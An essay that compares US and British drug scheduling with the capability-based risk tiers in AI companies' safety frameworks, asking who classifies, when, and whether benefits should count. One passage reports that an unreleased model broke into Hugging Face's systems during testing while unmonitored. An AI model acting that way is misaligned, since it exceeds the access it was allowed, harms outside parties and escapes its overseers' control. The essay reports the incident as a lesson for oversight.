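# What drug scheduling disputes teach about capability-based AI risk tiers

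## How drug schedules and AI risk tiers work

Drug scheduling sorts drugs into legal classes according to how dangerous they are and whether they have a legitimate use, with tighter controls on the more dangerous classes. Several large AI companies now sort AI models into similar levels, called risk tiers. They list in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous (helping an amateur make a biological weapon, say), test new models for those abilities, and commit to stronger protections for any model that has them.

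The American drug schedules date from 1970, and people have argued about them in agencies, courts and Congress ever since. AI companies introduced the first risk tiers in 2023, so there has been little time for disputes over them. That difference is the main reason to compare the two systems.

### The five schedules

The Controlled Substances Act (CSA) is the main federal drug law in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a legal overview for members of Congress, it replaced nearly all the earlier federal drug laws with one framework. Congress had two aims in passing it: to protect the public from dangerous drugs, and to keep the useful ones available to patients. (Britain followed in 1971 with the Misuse of Drugs Act, which has three classes, A, B and C, where the American law has five schedules.)

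Drug schedules run from I, the strictest, to V, the least strict. A drug's schedule depends on its potential for abuse and dependence, and on whether it has an accepted medical use in the United States.

| Schedule | Familiar examples | Lawful access |
|---|---|---|
| I | Heroin, LSD | Federally approved research only |
| II | Cocaine, fentanyl | From a practitioner or by prescription |
| III | Ketamine, anabolic steroids | From a practitioner or by prescription |
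| IV | Diazepam (Valium), alprazolam (Xanax) | From a practitioner or by prescription |
| V | Cough syrups with a little codeine | For a medical purpose, in practice usually by prescription |

American law puts cocaine in Schedule II and heroin in Schedule I because cocaine has an accepted medical use (surgeons numb the nose and throat with it) and heroin has none. Accepted medical use is the key difference between the top two schedules, since the potential for abuse can be equally high in both. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, and much of the dispute since then has been about whether it belongs there.

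Most medicines are not on any schedule. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices and regulates controlled drugs, estimated in 2010 that 10 to 11 percent of American prescriptions were for controlled substances. Congress explicitly excluded alcohol and tobacco from the Act, although either might otherwise qualify. The Act also generally doesn't cover a newly invented drug until somebody adds it to a schedule, except for some close relatives of drugs already scheduled.

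A drug's schedule determines nearly all the legal duties and penalties that apply to it. Manufacturers, distributors, doctors and pharmacies must register with the DEA, so that an authorised person is in charge of the drug at every step until it reaches a patient. Making, selling or possessing it outside that chain is a crime.

### Who schedules a drug

The law gives the Attorney General the power to schedule drugs, and the Attorney General has delegated it to DEA. Before starting the ordinary scheduling process, DEA must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation, which HHS assigns to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA evaluates the drug against the eight factors listed in the statute (the eight-factor analysis) and recommends whether to control it and in which schedule.

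FDA's scientific and medical findings bind DEA, and if FDA recommends no control at all, DEA may not schedule the drug. Within those limits DEA decides. In a 2023 letter to a member of Congress, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, DEA claimed "the final authority to schedule, reschedule, or deschedule a drug". (Rescheduling means moving a drug from one schedule to another, in either direction.)

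A drug can reach a schedule by four routes:

- Congress can pass a law that names the drug or a whole class of drugs, and it need not make any scientific findings first.
- DEA can make a rule in the ordinary way, with the FDA evaluation, public comments and the chance of a hearing, which can take years.
- DEA can issue a temporary order that puts a drug in Schedule I for up to two years, with a possible third, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety.
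- DEA can schedule a drug by order when a treaty obliges the United States to control it, without making the usual findings.

DEA also uses the ordinary process to move a drug to another schedule or take it off the list. DEA can start the process itself, HHS can request it, and any interested party can petition for it. If DEA denies a petition, the petitioner can go to court.

### Tiers for AI models

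In AI, the closest equivalent to the criteria for a drug schedule is a capability threshold, which describes an ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has it. These safeguards include filters on what the model will answer, monitoring of how people use it, protection against theft of the model, and limits on who gets access. Companies use tests called capability evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. They publish the thresholds and matching safeguards in a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" refers to the most capable current models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

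The levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are the easiest to compare with drug schedules, because there are only two and both have names. OpenAI sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of the three kinds of ability it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. A High model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical model would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

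In biology, for instance, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices (people with only a basic technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI must have protections against misuse in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

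Each model gets a separate rating in each risk area. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the ratings that OpenAI gave its two newest models in November 2026. Both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High in self-improvement. A drug normally has one schedule that covers every way it might do harm, so asking what tier a model is in is slightly odd, unlike asking what schedule a drug is in.

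OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023. It announced the rewrite in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for its November models, still uses both levels, with separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological abilities.

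Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions since September 2023, up to version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026. One of its thresholds concerns the production of novel chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns AI research, and a model crosses it by doubling the overall pace at which AI capabilities advance, relative to 2018 to 2024. The second version of the policy required Anthropic to raise its safeguards to the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard when a model crossed certain thresholds. ASL-3 had separate standards for security and deployment, so the number applied to the safeguards as much as to the model.

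Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now also publishes roadmaps with detailed safety goals and Risk Reports in which it quantifies the risk across all its deployed models. This makes its approach less like drug scheduling, since the DEA decides how to control a drug without first adding up the danger of all the drugs available.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a lower tier to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It reserves the framework's main levels, the Critical Capability Levels, for threats that call for the most rigorous governance and mitigation (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, reports that a model reaching one of these levels triggers proportionate assessment and mitigation when the risk is significant but not yet critical.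 Drug schedules similarly apply lighter controls to less dangerous drugs.

Governments also set thresholds for AI risk. European Union law uses training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training a model, as a first sign of risk. The advantage is that a regulator can apply this measure before anyone has tested what the model can do.

### Earlier comparisons

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI, has already compared AI risk tiers to drug schedules. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes five legally binding tiers, RT0 to RT4, which the institute describes as "akin to the five-tier U.S. classification of drugs" and to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

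Whether an AI system falls in RT1, RT2 or RT3 depends on how many of three traits it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, beats any human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it is in RT1. OpenAI's o3 is in RT2 because it is general and reasons at an expert level. A system with all three traits is in RT3, and its developer would need approval from a national authority before training it and a mathematical proof that it stays under control before deploying it. RT4 is based on computing power instead. It covers systems that use more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP) in training or 10^20 per second in use, which would be banned until countries agree to lift the ban.

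This tier scheme takes little from drug scheduling. A system's benefits have no effect on its tier, so the scheme has no counterpart to accepted medical use, which helps determine a drug's schedule under the Controlled Substances Act (CSA).

The institute's other drug example fits its proposal better. It points out that the FDA approves only medicines whose side effects fall below an acceptable level, and most of the proposal is likewise about proving a product safe before sale. RT4 comes closest to Schedule I because it is a near-total prohibition at the top of the scale. Like drug law, the proposal gives national authorities the last word rather than developers.

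Biosafety levels are a better-known pattern for AI tiers than drug schedules, and Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on them. American health agencies describe four levels of precaution for laboratories that handle germs. Researchers can work with harmless strains of *E. coli* on an open bench at level 1, while Ebola virus requires level 4, with sealed rooms and, in many such laboratories, full-body pressure suits. The levels grade the laboratory's precautions, which get stricter as the germs get more dangerous. This is arguably closer than drug scheduling to what AI companies are trying to do.

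Biosafety levels are less useful than drug schedules for understanding disputes over classification. Specialists argue about which level a virus needs, but few people outside the laboratory have a direct stake in the answer. Patients, manufacturers, police forces and prisoners all have a stake in how a drug is scheduled, and the law gives some of them a way to press their case. AI models are closer to drugs in this respect because they have paying customers and companies whose income depends on them.

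### Who does the classifying

The two systems differ mainly in who does the classifying. A public agency classifies drugs under a statute, and outsiders can usually take part in the procedure and courts can usually review it. AI companies mostly classify their own models. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

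An AI company can rate its own model very quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1, 25 days after the announcement. It was the first time the company had placed a model at that level. By comparison, the DEA must give 30 days' notice before it can issue even a temporary scheduling order. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but it decided the rating itself.

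OpenAI gave its own model Astra its most serious risk rating and held up work as a result, which is some evidence against the worry that companies grade their own products leniently. But a company can also misjudge its model in good faith. That same summer, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. If nobody outside the company is assessing the model, such a mistake may come to light only when something goes wrong.

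Governments have begun to place some legal requirements on company frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has been able to request outside review of Risk Reports. Under both arrangements, the company still rates its own models.

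The two systems also differ in timing. DEA schedules drugs that already exist and that people usually already misuse. For a temporary order, it must consider the history and current pattern of abuse. OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023, well before any model came near them, and it accepts that a new kind of risk may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened. When a model approaches a threshold, there may be no injuries to count, and the company must rely on test results and expert judgment.

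The history of drug scheduling can still inform three questions about AI tiers: how to set a threshold, how to revise it when models or evidence change, and how someone can contest a classification. The CSA has a legal procedure for each, and disputes have tested all three. For AI, the company that built the model still answers most of these questions.

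## How schedules weigh danger against legitimate use

In drug scheduling, potential for abuse is a matter of degree, while accepted medical use is a yes-or-no question, and the DEA never has to balance one against the other. AI companies mostly leave legitimate use out of their risk tiers. The case for including it is easier to judge after seeing how it affects drug scheduling.

### Three findings and eight factors

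DEA must ordinarily make three findings before it can put a drug in a schedule. Section 812(b) of title 21 of the U.S. Code lists them (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules*, 2024).

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Safety or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision |
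| II | High | Yes, possibly with severe restrictions | Abuse may cause severe dependence |
| III | Less than drugs in I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV |

A drug with no medical use can only be placed in Schedule I. If a drug does have a medical use, it can be placed in any of the other schedules, and the lower its potential for abuse, the lighter the schedule.

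Congress never said how much abuse potential is "high", and it defined the abuse potential of drugs in Schedules III, IV and V only by comparison with the schedules above them. DEA therefore places a new drug by comparing it with drugs already on the list. If Congress put a drug in the wrong schedule in 1970, drugs later compared with it can be misplaced too.

The medical-use test is crude in another way, because it ignores the size of the benefit. A medicine that modestly helps a few patients passes just as one that saves thousands of lives does. The test also counts only treatment as a benefit. Kreit's *Controlled Substances, Uncontrolled Law* (2013) points out that distributing or possessing a controlled drug for recreation is illegal whatever its schedule, so the pleasure people get from a drug never counts in its favour.

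Before making any of the findings, DEA must consider eight factors, listed in section 811(c):

1. how open the drug is to abuse, in itself or compared with other drugs
2. what science shows about its effects on the body
3. the general state of scientific knowledge about it
4. the history and present pattern of its abuse
5. how widespread, lasting and serious that abuse is
6. any risk to public health
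7. how far it causes mental or physical dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled drug, meaning a chemical from which people make one

DEA must consider eight factors and reach a set of conclusions, called findings. Congress attached no weights to the factors, which are almost entirely about danger. None of them mentions medical use, although DEA can consider research on treatment under the third. Legitimate use therefore affects scheduling mainly through the findings.

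Congress also divided the factors between the two departments. HHS considers the second, third, sixth, seventh and eighth, along with any scientific or medical aspects of the other three, which concern abuse and its history. In *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, Marks argues that this division has since collapsed and that law enforcement officials have taken over judgments Congress meant for public health experts.

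### Heroin and fentanyl

Heroin and fentanyl show how much accepted medical use alone can affect a drug's schedule. Both are opioids that produce euphoria and dependence, and an overdose of either can stop a person's breathing. Fentanyl is roughly fifty times as potent, yet because it has an accepted medical use, it is in Schedule II, which has lighter controls than heroin's Schedule I.

Congress placed heroin in Schedule I and fentanyl in Schedule II when it passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970. No agency had to make findings first, but the Act's criteria for each schedule explain the placements. Both drugs have a high potential for abuse and can cause severe dependence, so heroin would meet those criteria for Schedule II as easily as fentanyl does. But American anaesthetists use fentanyl in surgery and doctors prescribe it for severe cancer pain, while heroin has no accepted medical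 use in the United States. Schedule I also requires a lack of accepted safety under medical supervision, which adds little here because doctors can hardly accept the safety of a treatment they don't use.

The American test counts only medical use accepted in the United States, so heroin can fail it even though British doctors prescribe the drug for severe pain under the name diamorphine. Britain also classifies danger and medical use separately. Its three classes set criminal penalties according to harm, while schedules in regulations govern who may prescribe, supply or hold a drug. Heroin, fentanyl and LSD are all in Class A, but heroin and fentanyl are in a schedule that allows prescribing, and LSD is in a stricter one.

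Because the American system has a single list, people easily read it as a ranking of danger. In 2015 Chuck Rosenberg, then head of the DEA, said that marijuana was "probably not" as dangerous as heroin and added "I'm not an expert". After a week of mockery, he conceded that heroin was clearly more dangerous. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, uses this as an example of the awkward positions officials have taken to defend marijuana's place in Schedule I. Rosenberg could have said from the start that heroin was clearly more dangerous without contradicting the law, because Schedule I does not rank the drugs within it, and one can be far more dangerous than another.

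### A drug that fits no schedule

The table of findings has a hole in it. Suppose a drug has some potential for abuse, though not a high one, and no doctor uses it. It can't go in Schedule I, which requires a high potential for abuse, and it can't go in any of the others, which require a medical use. Section 812(b) also forbids DEA to place a drug in a schedule without that schedule's findings. (Treaty obligations and immediate precursors are exceptions.)

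Read literally, the Act therefore leaves such a drug uncontrolled. That might be sensible if hardly anyone would misuse the drug, but it is perverse if the drug has a moderate potential for abuse, because finding a medical use for it would bring it under control for the first time.

DEA puts any drug of abuse without an accepted medical use in Schedule I. Under this reading, the "high potential for abuse" criterion has no effect on which drugs go there. The federal appeals court in Washington objected in *NORML v. DEA* (1977) that if medical use decides the matter, the other findings are irrelevant. Mikos (2024) argues that DEA should stop requiring Schedule I for every drug without a medical use, and proposes a more flexible test for what belongs there.

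The *Petitioners Joint Post Hearing Brief* (2025), a legal filing that the reform group Students for Sensible Drug Policy published, starts with potential for abuse instead. It assigns drugs with less than a high potential for abuse to Schedules III, IV or V. If such a drug has no medical use, no schedule fits both findings. The brief's rule would have to ignore the lack of medical use, just as DEA's rule ignores the lower potential for abuse.

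In practice, DEA seldom has to admit to the problem because of how it measures abuse. According to Kreit, DEA gives great weight to how many people take a drug on their own initiative, and it has repeatedly cited marijuana's many regular users as a sign of high abuse potential. But if no doctor prescribes a drug, people can only take it on their own initiative. All use of a drug with no accepted medical use therefore counts as abuse, so failing the medical-use test also raises the drug's abuse rating, and a popular drug gets a high rating almost automatically.

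In its 2023 review of marijuana, HHS replaced DEA's tests for abuse potential and medical use with more lenient ones. Kreit expects this split to force DEA to give up its old approach, partly because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Under a looser test, more drugs would qualify as having an accepted medical use, and fewer would be put in Schedule I for lacking one.

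Mikos's approach would still leave Schedule I as the only place for a drug with no medical use. Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, propose adding two schedules for nonmedical use, one for harm reduction and one for managed access to a legal market. This is the cleaner fix, but it needs Congress, whereas DEA could adopt Mikos's approach without a new law.

Similar drugs can be in very different schedules because only some have an accepted medical use. The Drug Enforcement Administration permanently placed five benzodiazepines, including etizolam, in Schedule I from April 1, 2026. Valium and Xanax, also benzodiazepines, are in Schedule IV. Some of the five are stronger than Valium, which might justify stricter control, but the agency could not have put them in Schedule I for strength alone if American doctors had an accepted use for them.

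### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how DEA and FDA apply these criteria. It published the results on September 23, 2026, as report GAO-26-108623.

GAO reviewed 208 substances that DEA acted on between 2020 and 2025. The law required DEA to request and consider an HHS evaluation for 95 of them, and DEA did so every time. The other 113 presumably went through temporary orders and other routes that need no evaluation. DEA had published final decisions on 84 of the 95 by GAO's cutoff, and all 84 matched HHS's recommendations. These figures come from a blog post, *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), and from *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (The Drug Report, 2026), published by an outlet that opposes rescheduling marijuana. *DEA Judge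 Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026), published in the pro-cannabis magazine High Times, also reports the 84 matching decisions.

HHS and DEA agreed in all 84 cases, but the law itself produces much of that agreement because HHS's findings bind DEA. A 2024 Justice Department opinion softened this only slightly, saying that DEA still owes those findings significant deference once it opens formal rulemaking. The count does weaken the idea that DEA routinely overrules the scientists, at least in recent years, but it doesn't show whether the two agencies would treat two similar drugs alike.

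GAO found that DEA had no written policies or procedures for how its staff evaluate or schedule substances. DEA also had not assigned roles for any of the four scheduling routes within its Diversion Control Division, the office responsible. FDA had no written policies on how its staff evaluate substances or develop recommendations. GAO warned that these gaps "may pose a risk to the consistency" of both agencies' future work.

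DEA told GAO that the statute was already clear and that its staff were qualified scientists with advanced degrees. FDA replied that each evaluation was so individual that a written policy might not fit, and that staff learned the eight-factor analysis through "person to person training". FDA gave the better reason, since drugs do differ. But a written method can leave room for judgment, and without one a new employee cannot check whether colleagues applied the same factor differently five years earlier.

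The most striking gap was in the main criterion, "potential for abuse". FDA has never defined the term or what makes the potential high, and its officials said they rely on "professional judgment". They acknowledged that this is difficult when nothing on the schedules is similar enough to compare a substance to, and gave the example of xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into street drugs. Bureaucracy Times reports that DEA's request for an evaluation of xylazine spent three years with FDA, and that DEA still had not finished its own review by the spring of 2026.

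GAO also found that FDA's agreement with the National Institute on Drug Abuse, the government's main addiction research body, was more than forty years old and referred to FDA offices that no longer exist. Both agencies confirmed that it needed revision. According to The Drug Report, every agency involved accepted GAO's recommendations.

Both sides quickly began using the report in the dispute over marijuana. On September 29, DEA's chief administrative law judge, Derek Julius, paused the hearing on moving marijuana to Schedule III while deciding whether to admit the report as evidence. Three opponents of the move had asked for the pause. The Drug Report stressed FDA's statement to GAO that its newer test for medical use was only "an additional framework", while Hasse stressed that GAO had made no finding about cannabis. *DEA Is OK With Including New Report In Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing*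 (Angell, 2026) describes how DEA accepted the report into the record but wanted no further briefing, while opponents sought new testimony and documents. By the end of October, the two sides were still arguing over whether GAO's findings undermined the proposal, according to *DEA Says Trump's Marijuana Rescheduling Move Isn't Weakened By Federal Watchdog Report* (Angell, 2026). Both could draw on the report because the missing procedures cast a little doubt on every evaluation without singling any out.

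### AI tiers that measure only danger

AI company thresholds resemble drug scheduling based on the eight factors alone, without the finding on medical use. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks a kind of ability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. None of these criteria concerns the ability's benefits. The company considers those later, when it chooses safeguards and decides who may use the model.

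If a model can read an operating system's code, find security flaws that nobody knew about, and write working attacks on them, criminals could use it to break into computers. The operating system's maintainers could use it to find the same flaws and repair them first. Even the attack code would help them, because it proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgent the repair is.

Under a scheme based only on danger, testers would run the model against well-defended practice systems and count the successful attacks. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity includes automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Its Critical threshold includes developing working attacks on many hardened, critical systems without human help. A model that could do this would be rated Critical, no matter how much the maintainers wanted it.

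The company would then secure the model against theft, decide which requests to block, and perhaps give trusted maintainers fuller access than the public. A Critical rating doesn't determine whether people may use a model, since OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and the model is publicly available.

A scheme built like section 812(b) would require three findings about the same model. The first would rest on the same tests and would again be high. The second would be whether defenders had an accepted use for the ability, and the third whether they could use it safely under supervision, with identity checks and activity records. If the answers to the last two were yes, the model would go in the equivalent of Schedule II and be available to registered users; if they were no, it would go in the equivalent of Schedule I and only approved researchers could use it.

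Suppose experience showed that maintainers could not repair flaws as fast as the model found them, and that attackers were gaining more than defenders. Under the second scheme, the model might lose its accepted use and move up a tier, even though its abilities had not changed. Under the first, it would stay Critical, and the company could tighten access without changing the rating. Both schemes could end with the same people using the model, but they differ in when someone must decide that the use is worth the risk and in whether that decision leaves a public record.

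### Should a threshold include benefits?

The best argument for including benefits in the threshold is that it puts the company's judgment of them on record. The company already weighs benefits when it decides who gets access. If the classification leaves them out, the company may never have to explain why it thought defenders would gain more than attackers. In drug law, the medical-use finding is public, and opponents can challenge it in a hearing or in court, as they are doing with marijuana.

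Withholding a useful model also does harm, which a test based only on danger leaves out. If software maintainers go without the flaw-finding model, some flaws will stay unfixed until a criminal finds them by other means. How much that omission matters depends on what the tier triggers. If a high tier requires stronger safeguards, the company can still weigh benefits when it designs them. A ban, such as the one in the top tier of the Future of Life Institute's proposal, leaves no later chance to weigh them. The case for considering benefits before assigning a tier is therefore stronger when the consequence is more automatic.

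The main problem with copying the medical-use gate is that nearly every AI model would pass it. A drug has a few effects, and doctors may have no use for any of them. A general model writes letters, translates text and debugs programs for paying customers from its first day on sale, so showing that it has some legitimate use would distinguish it from almost no other model. Whoever assigns the tiers would have to ask about the dangerous ability in particular. For the flaw-finding model, they would ask whether defenders need its working attacks, and whether a weaker model would serve them nearly as well.

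Someone would also have to judge how useful an AI model is. For a new medicine, FDA makes that judgment when it approves the drug based on trials. If HHS recommends a schedule from II to V, DEA must issue a rule within 90 days of receiving both the approval and the recommendation. DEA therefore gets the judgment about benefit from an agency that doesn't sell the drug. AI has no equivalent, so a company would be certifying the usefulness of its own product. It has the same conflict of interest when it tests for danger, but a count of successful attacks is harder to slant than a forecast of benefits to defenders.

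Restricting access to every new AI capability from the start would bring another problem from drug law. Mikos argues that it is virtually impossible for a drug already in Schedule I to meet either DEA's or HHS's test for medical use. A new AI capability likewise has no accepted use on the day testers discover it. If the model were therefore confined to a few researchers, defenders would have little chance to show how it could help them.

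Lawrence and Pozen argue that drug policy involves political questions that no expert discipline can answer, and for that reason they want more kinds of people to take part in scheduling. AI risk tiers raise the same kind of question, such as how many break-ins at hospitals would be acceptable in exchange for safer software elsewhere. Building the answer into a capability threshold would make a value judgment look like a test result, and leaving it to the company's access decisions would also hide that judgment.

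Security around the flaw-finding model should depend only on how dangerous it is, because a thief who steals it gets all of its abilities, whatever good it was doing for defenders. Access should also depend on usefulness, since it makes sense to let some people use a dangerous tool only if they will do something worthwhile with it. This suggests keeping two separate lists, as Britain does. The model would keep its Critical rating however useful it was, and the company would publish a separate decision on who may use it and for what. The company would also give its reasons, so that both maintainers who were refused access and people who feared attacks would have a specific decision to challenge.

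## Ranking drugs and AI models by a number

Regulators would have less to argue about if they could measure danger instead of judging it. If every drug had a harm score, nobody would need to interpret an undefined term like "potential for abuse". An AI company would also find it harder to dispute a model's risk tier if the tier were based on a number. Researchers have tried to produce such numbers for both drugs and AI models.

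### Scoring twenty drugs

In *Drug harms in the UK*, published in The Lancet, Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) ranked 20 drugs by how much harm they do in Britain. They used multi-criteria decision analysis, a method for comparing options that differ in many ways. The analyst lists the criteria, scores every option on each one, gives each criterion a weight, and adds up the weighted scores.

The study judged drugs on 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to the person taking the drug, such as death, damage to health, dependence, and the loss of a job or home. The other seven covered harm to others, such as injury, crime, family breakdown, and economic cost. Members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which Nutt had founded earlier that year, scored the drugs in a one-day workshop with two invited specialists. On each criterion, they gave the most harmful drug 100 points and scored the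 rest relative to it, so 50 meant half as harmful and zero meant no harm.

To set each criterion's weight, the group asked how much the worst drug differed from a harmless one on that criterion, and how much they cared about the difference. A criterion therefore gets a low weight, however serious it sounds, if even the worst drug does little damage on it.

Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Methamphetamine was fourth with 33. Cannabis was eighth with 20, a little below tobacco. Ecstasy scored 9 and LSD 7, although British law puts both in Class A with heroin and does not classify alcohol.

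### How the weights decide the winner

Heroin, crack and methamphetamine did more harm to their users than alcohol did. Alcohol ranked first overall because of its harm to others, for which it scored 46 points. Heroin, the next worst on that measure, scored 21. The committee gave harm to others 54 percent of the total weight and harm to users 46 percent.

Readers can use the published subtotals to test other weights. The first two rows below show each subtotal rescaled from 0 to 100, and the remaining rows show the rescaled subtotals recombined.

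| | Alcohol | Crack cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | 57 | 80 |
| Harm to others | 85 | 31 |
| Total, 46% weight on users (as published) | 72 | 54 |
| Total, 70% weight on users | 65 | 65 |
| Total, 80% weight on users | 63 | 70 |

When harm to users gets 70 percent of the weight, alcohol and crack tie. Above that, crack ranks as more harmful, without any new evidence about either drug. Nutt and colleagues took the size of the change needed as a sign that their ranking was stable. That is fair if people's weights differ only a little. But a doctor whose patient asks which drug would hurt them most should put all the weight on harm to users, while a police chief might put nearly all of it on harm to others. Both weightings are reasonable, and they give different answers because they serve different decisions.

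The scores are judgments too, although specialists seem to agree on them. In 2015, van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues published a second round of scoring by 40 experts from across the European Union, whose scores put the drugs in almost the same order. The first result is therefore unlikely to have been a quirk of one workshop. But neither this agreement nor any other observation could show that the weights were right.

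### From a score to a schedule

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) attacked the whole project in the journal Addiction, calling it a "false promise from false premises" in their title. They argued that no single number can represent a drug's harmfulness, and that even if one could, a government could not determine the right legal controls from it.

One difficulty is choosing what to count, because harm per dose, per user and to the whole country can each put drugs in a different order. Alcohol does so much harm in Britain partly because most adults drink it. A rare drug that killed one user in fifty could do far less total harm than alcohol, but it would be strange to call it safer.

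The link from harm to legal control is even weaker. A legislator deciding whether to ban a drug needs to know how much harm the ban would prevent and what new harm it would cause. Even if alcohol's score of 72 is right, banning it could still be a mistake, as most Americans concluded after Prohibition. The law also affects the score. Some heroin users steal because illegal heroin is expensive, and some die because they can't tell how strong it is. If strict control adds to a drug's harm, using the harm score to justify that control is circular.

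The Lancet paper had already conceded part of this, acknowledging that many harms depend on a drug's availability and legal status, that an ideal model would separate the harm done by drugs from the harm done by drug laws, and that the committee had scored no benefits. Nutt's reply to Caulkins and colleagues was titled *Let not the best be the enemy of the good*. On this view, an open and imperfect scale still improves on the existing classes, which are supposed to reflect harm but have no scores that anyone can check.

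The reply works well as a criticism of British law, because a government that says its classes reflect harm should explain why LSD, with a score of 7, is in the top class. It works less well as a defence of scheduling by score, because the study gave no cut-off points. The gap between crack at 54 and methamphetamine at 33 is a natural place for one. Below that, the scores fall in small steps (27, 26, 23, 20, 19), so someone would have to choose where to divide the classes.

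### Cannabis and the dismissed adviser

British ministers and their scientists had already disagreed about that choice. The Misuse of Drugs Act requires the government to consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before moving a drug to another class, but the government can reject the advice. In 2002 the council recommended moving cannabis from Class B to Class C, the lowest class, and the government did so in January 2004. Ministers then asked twice for a review, and both times the council advised them to leave cannabis in Class C.

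In May 2008, Home Secretary Jacqui Smith announced that cannabis would go back to Class B anyway. The change took effect in January 2009 and raised the maximum prison sentence for possession from two years to five, while the maximum for dealing stayed at 14 years. Smith wanted to err on the side of caution because of stronger strains of the drug and uncertainty about its long-term effects on mental health.

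By then Nutt was the council's chair, and he continued the argument in public. In early 2009 he published an article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. The council advised moving ecstasy down from Class A, but Smith refused. In October a research centre published a lecture in which Nutt criticised the decision on cannabis and ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt on October 30, saying that nobody could be "both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". Several council members, including King, resigned in protest. Nutt set up the independent committee a few months later, and the Lancet study was among its first projects.

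Smith and the council mostly had the same evidence. How often cannabis leads to psychosis is a scientific question, and a minister had no better way to estimate it than the council did. Smith was entitled to overrule the council on how cautious to be when the estimate is uncertain, because that is a political decision. Whether a higher class would deter young people from smoking cannabis is also a factual question, though ministers tend to treat it as theirs to decide.

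The council had also crossed the line between facts and values, because the law required it to recommend a class, and each class carries a prison sentence. Pharmacology can't establish that a given level of harm deserves two years in prison rather than five. If the council had reported only the harms and left the class to ministers, Smith would have had to defend the sentence on its own merits. In 2010 the government published principles for its treatment of scientific advisers. These protect advisers' academic freedom, and ministers are expected to explain why they reject advice. Such explanations make it easier to see whether the two sides disagree about facts or values, though they don't settle who is right.

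### Expected harm as a threshold for AI

The closest thing AI has to a harm score is an estimate of expected harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that companies and regulators specify how much expected harm is too much. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, whereas a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a risk threshold might be that a model must not increase the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

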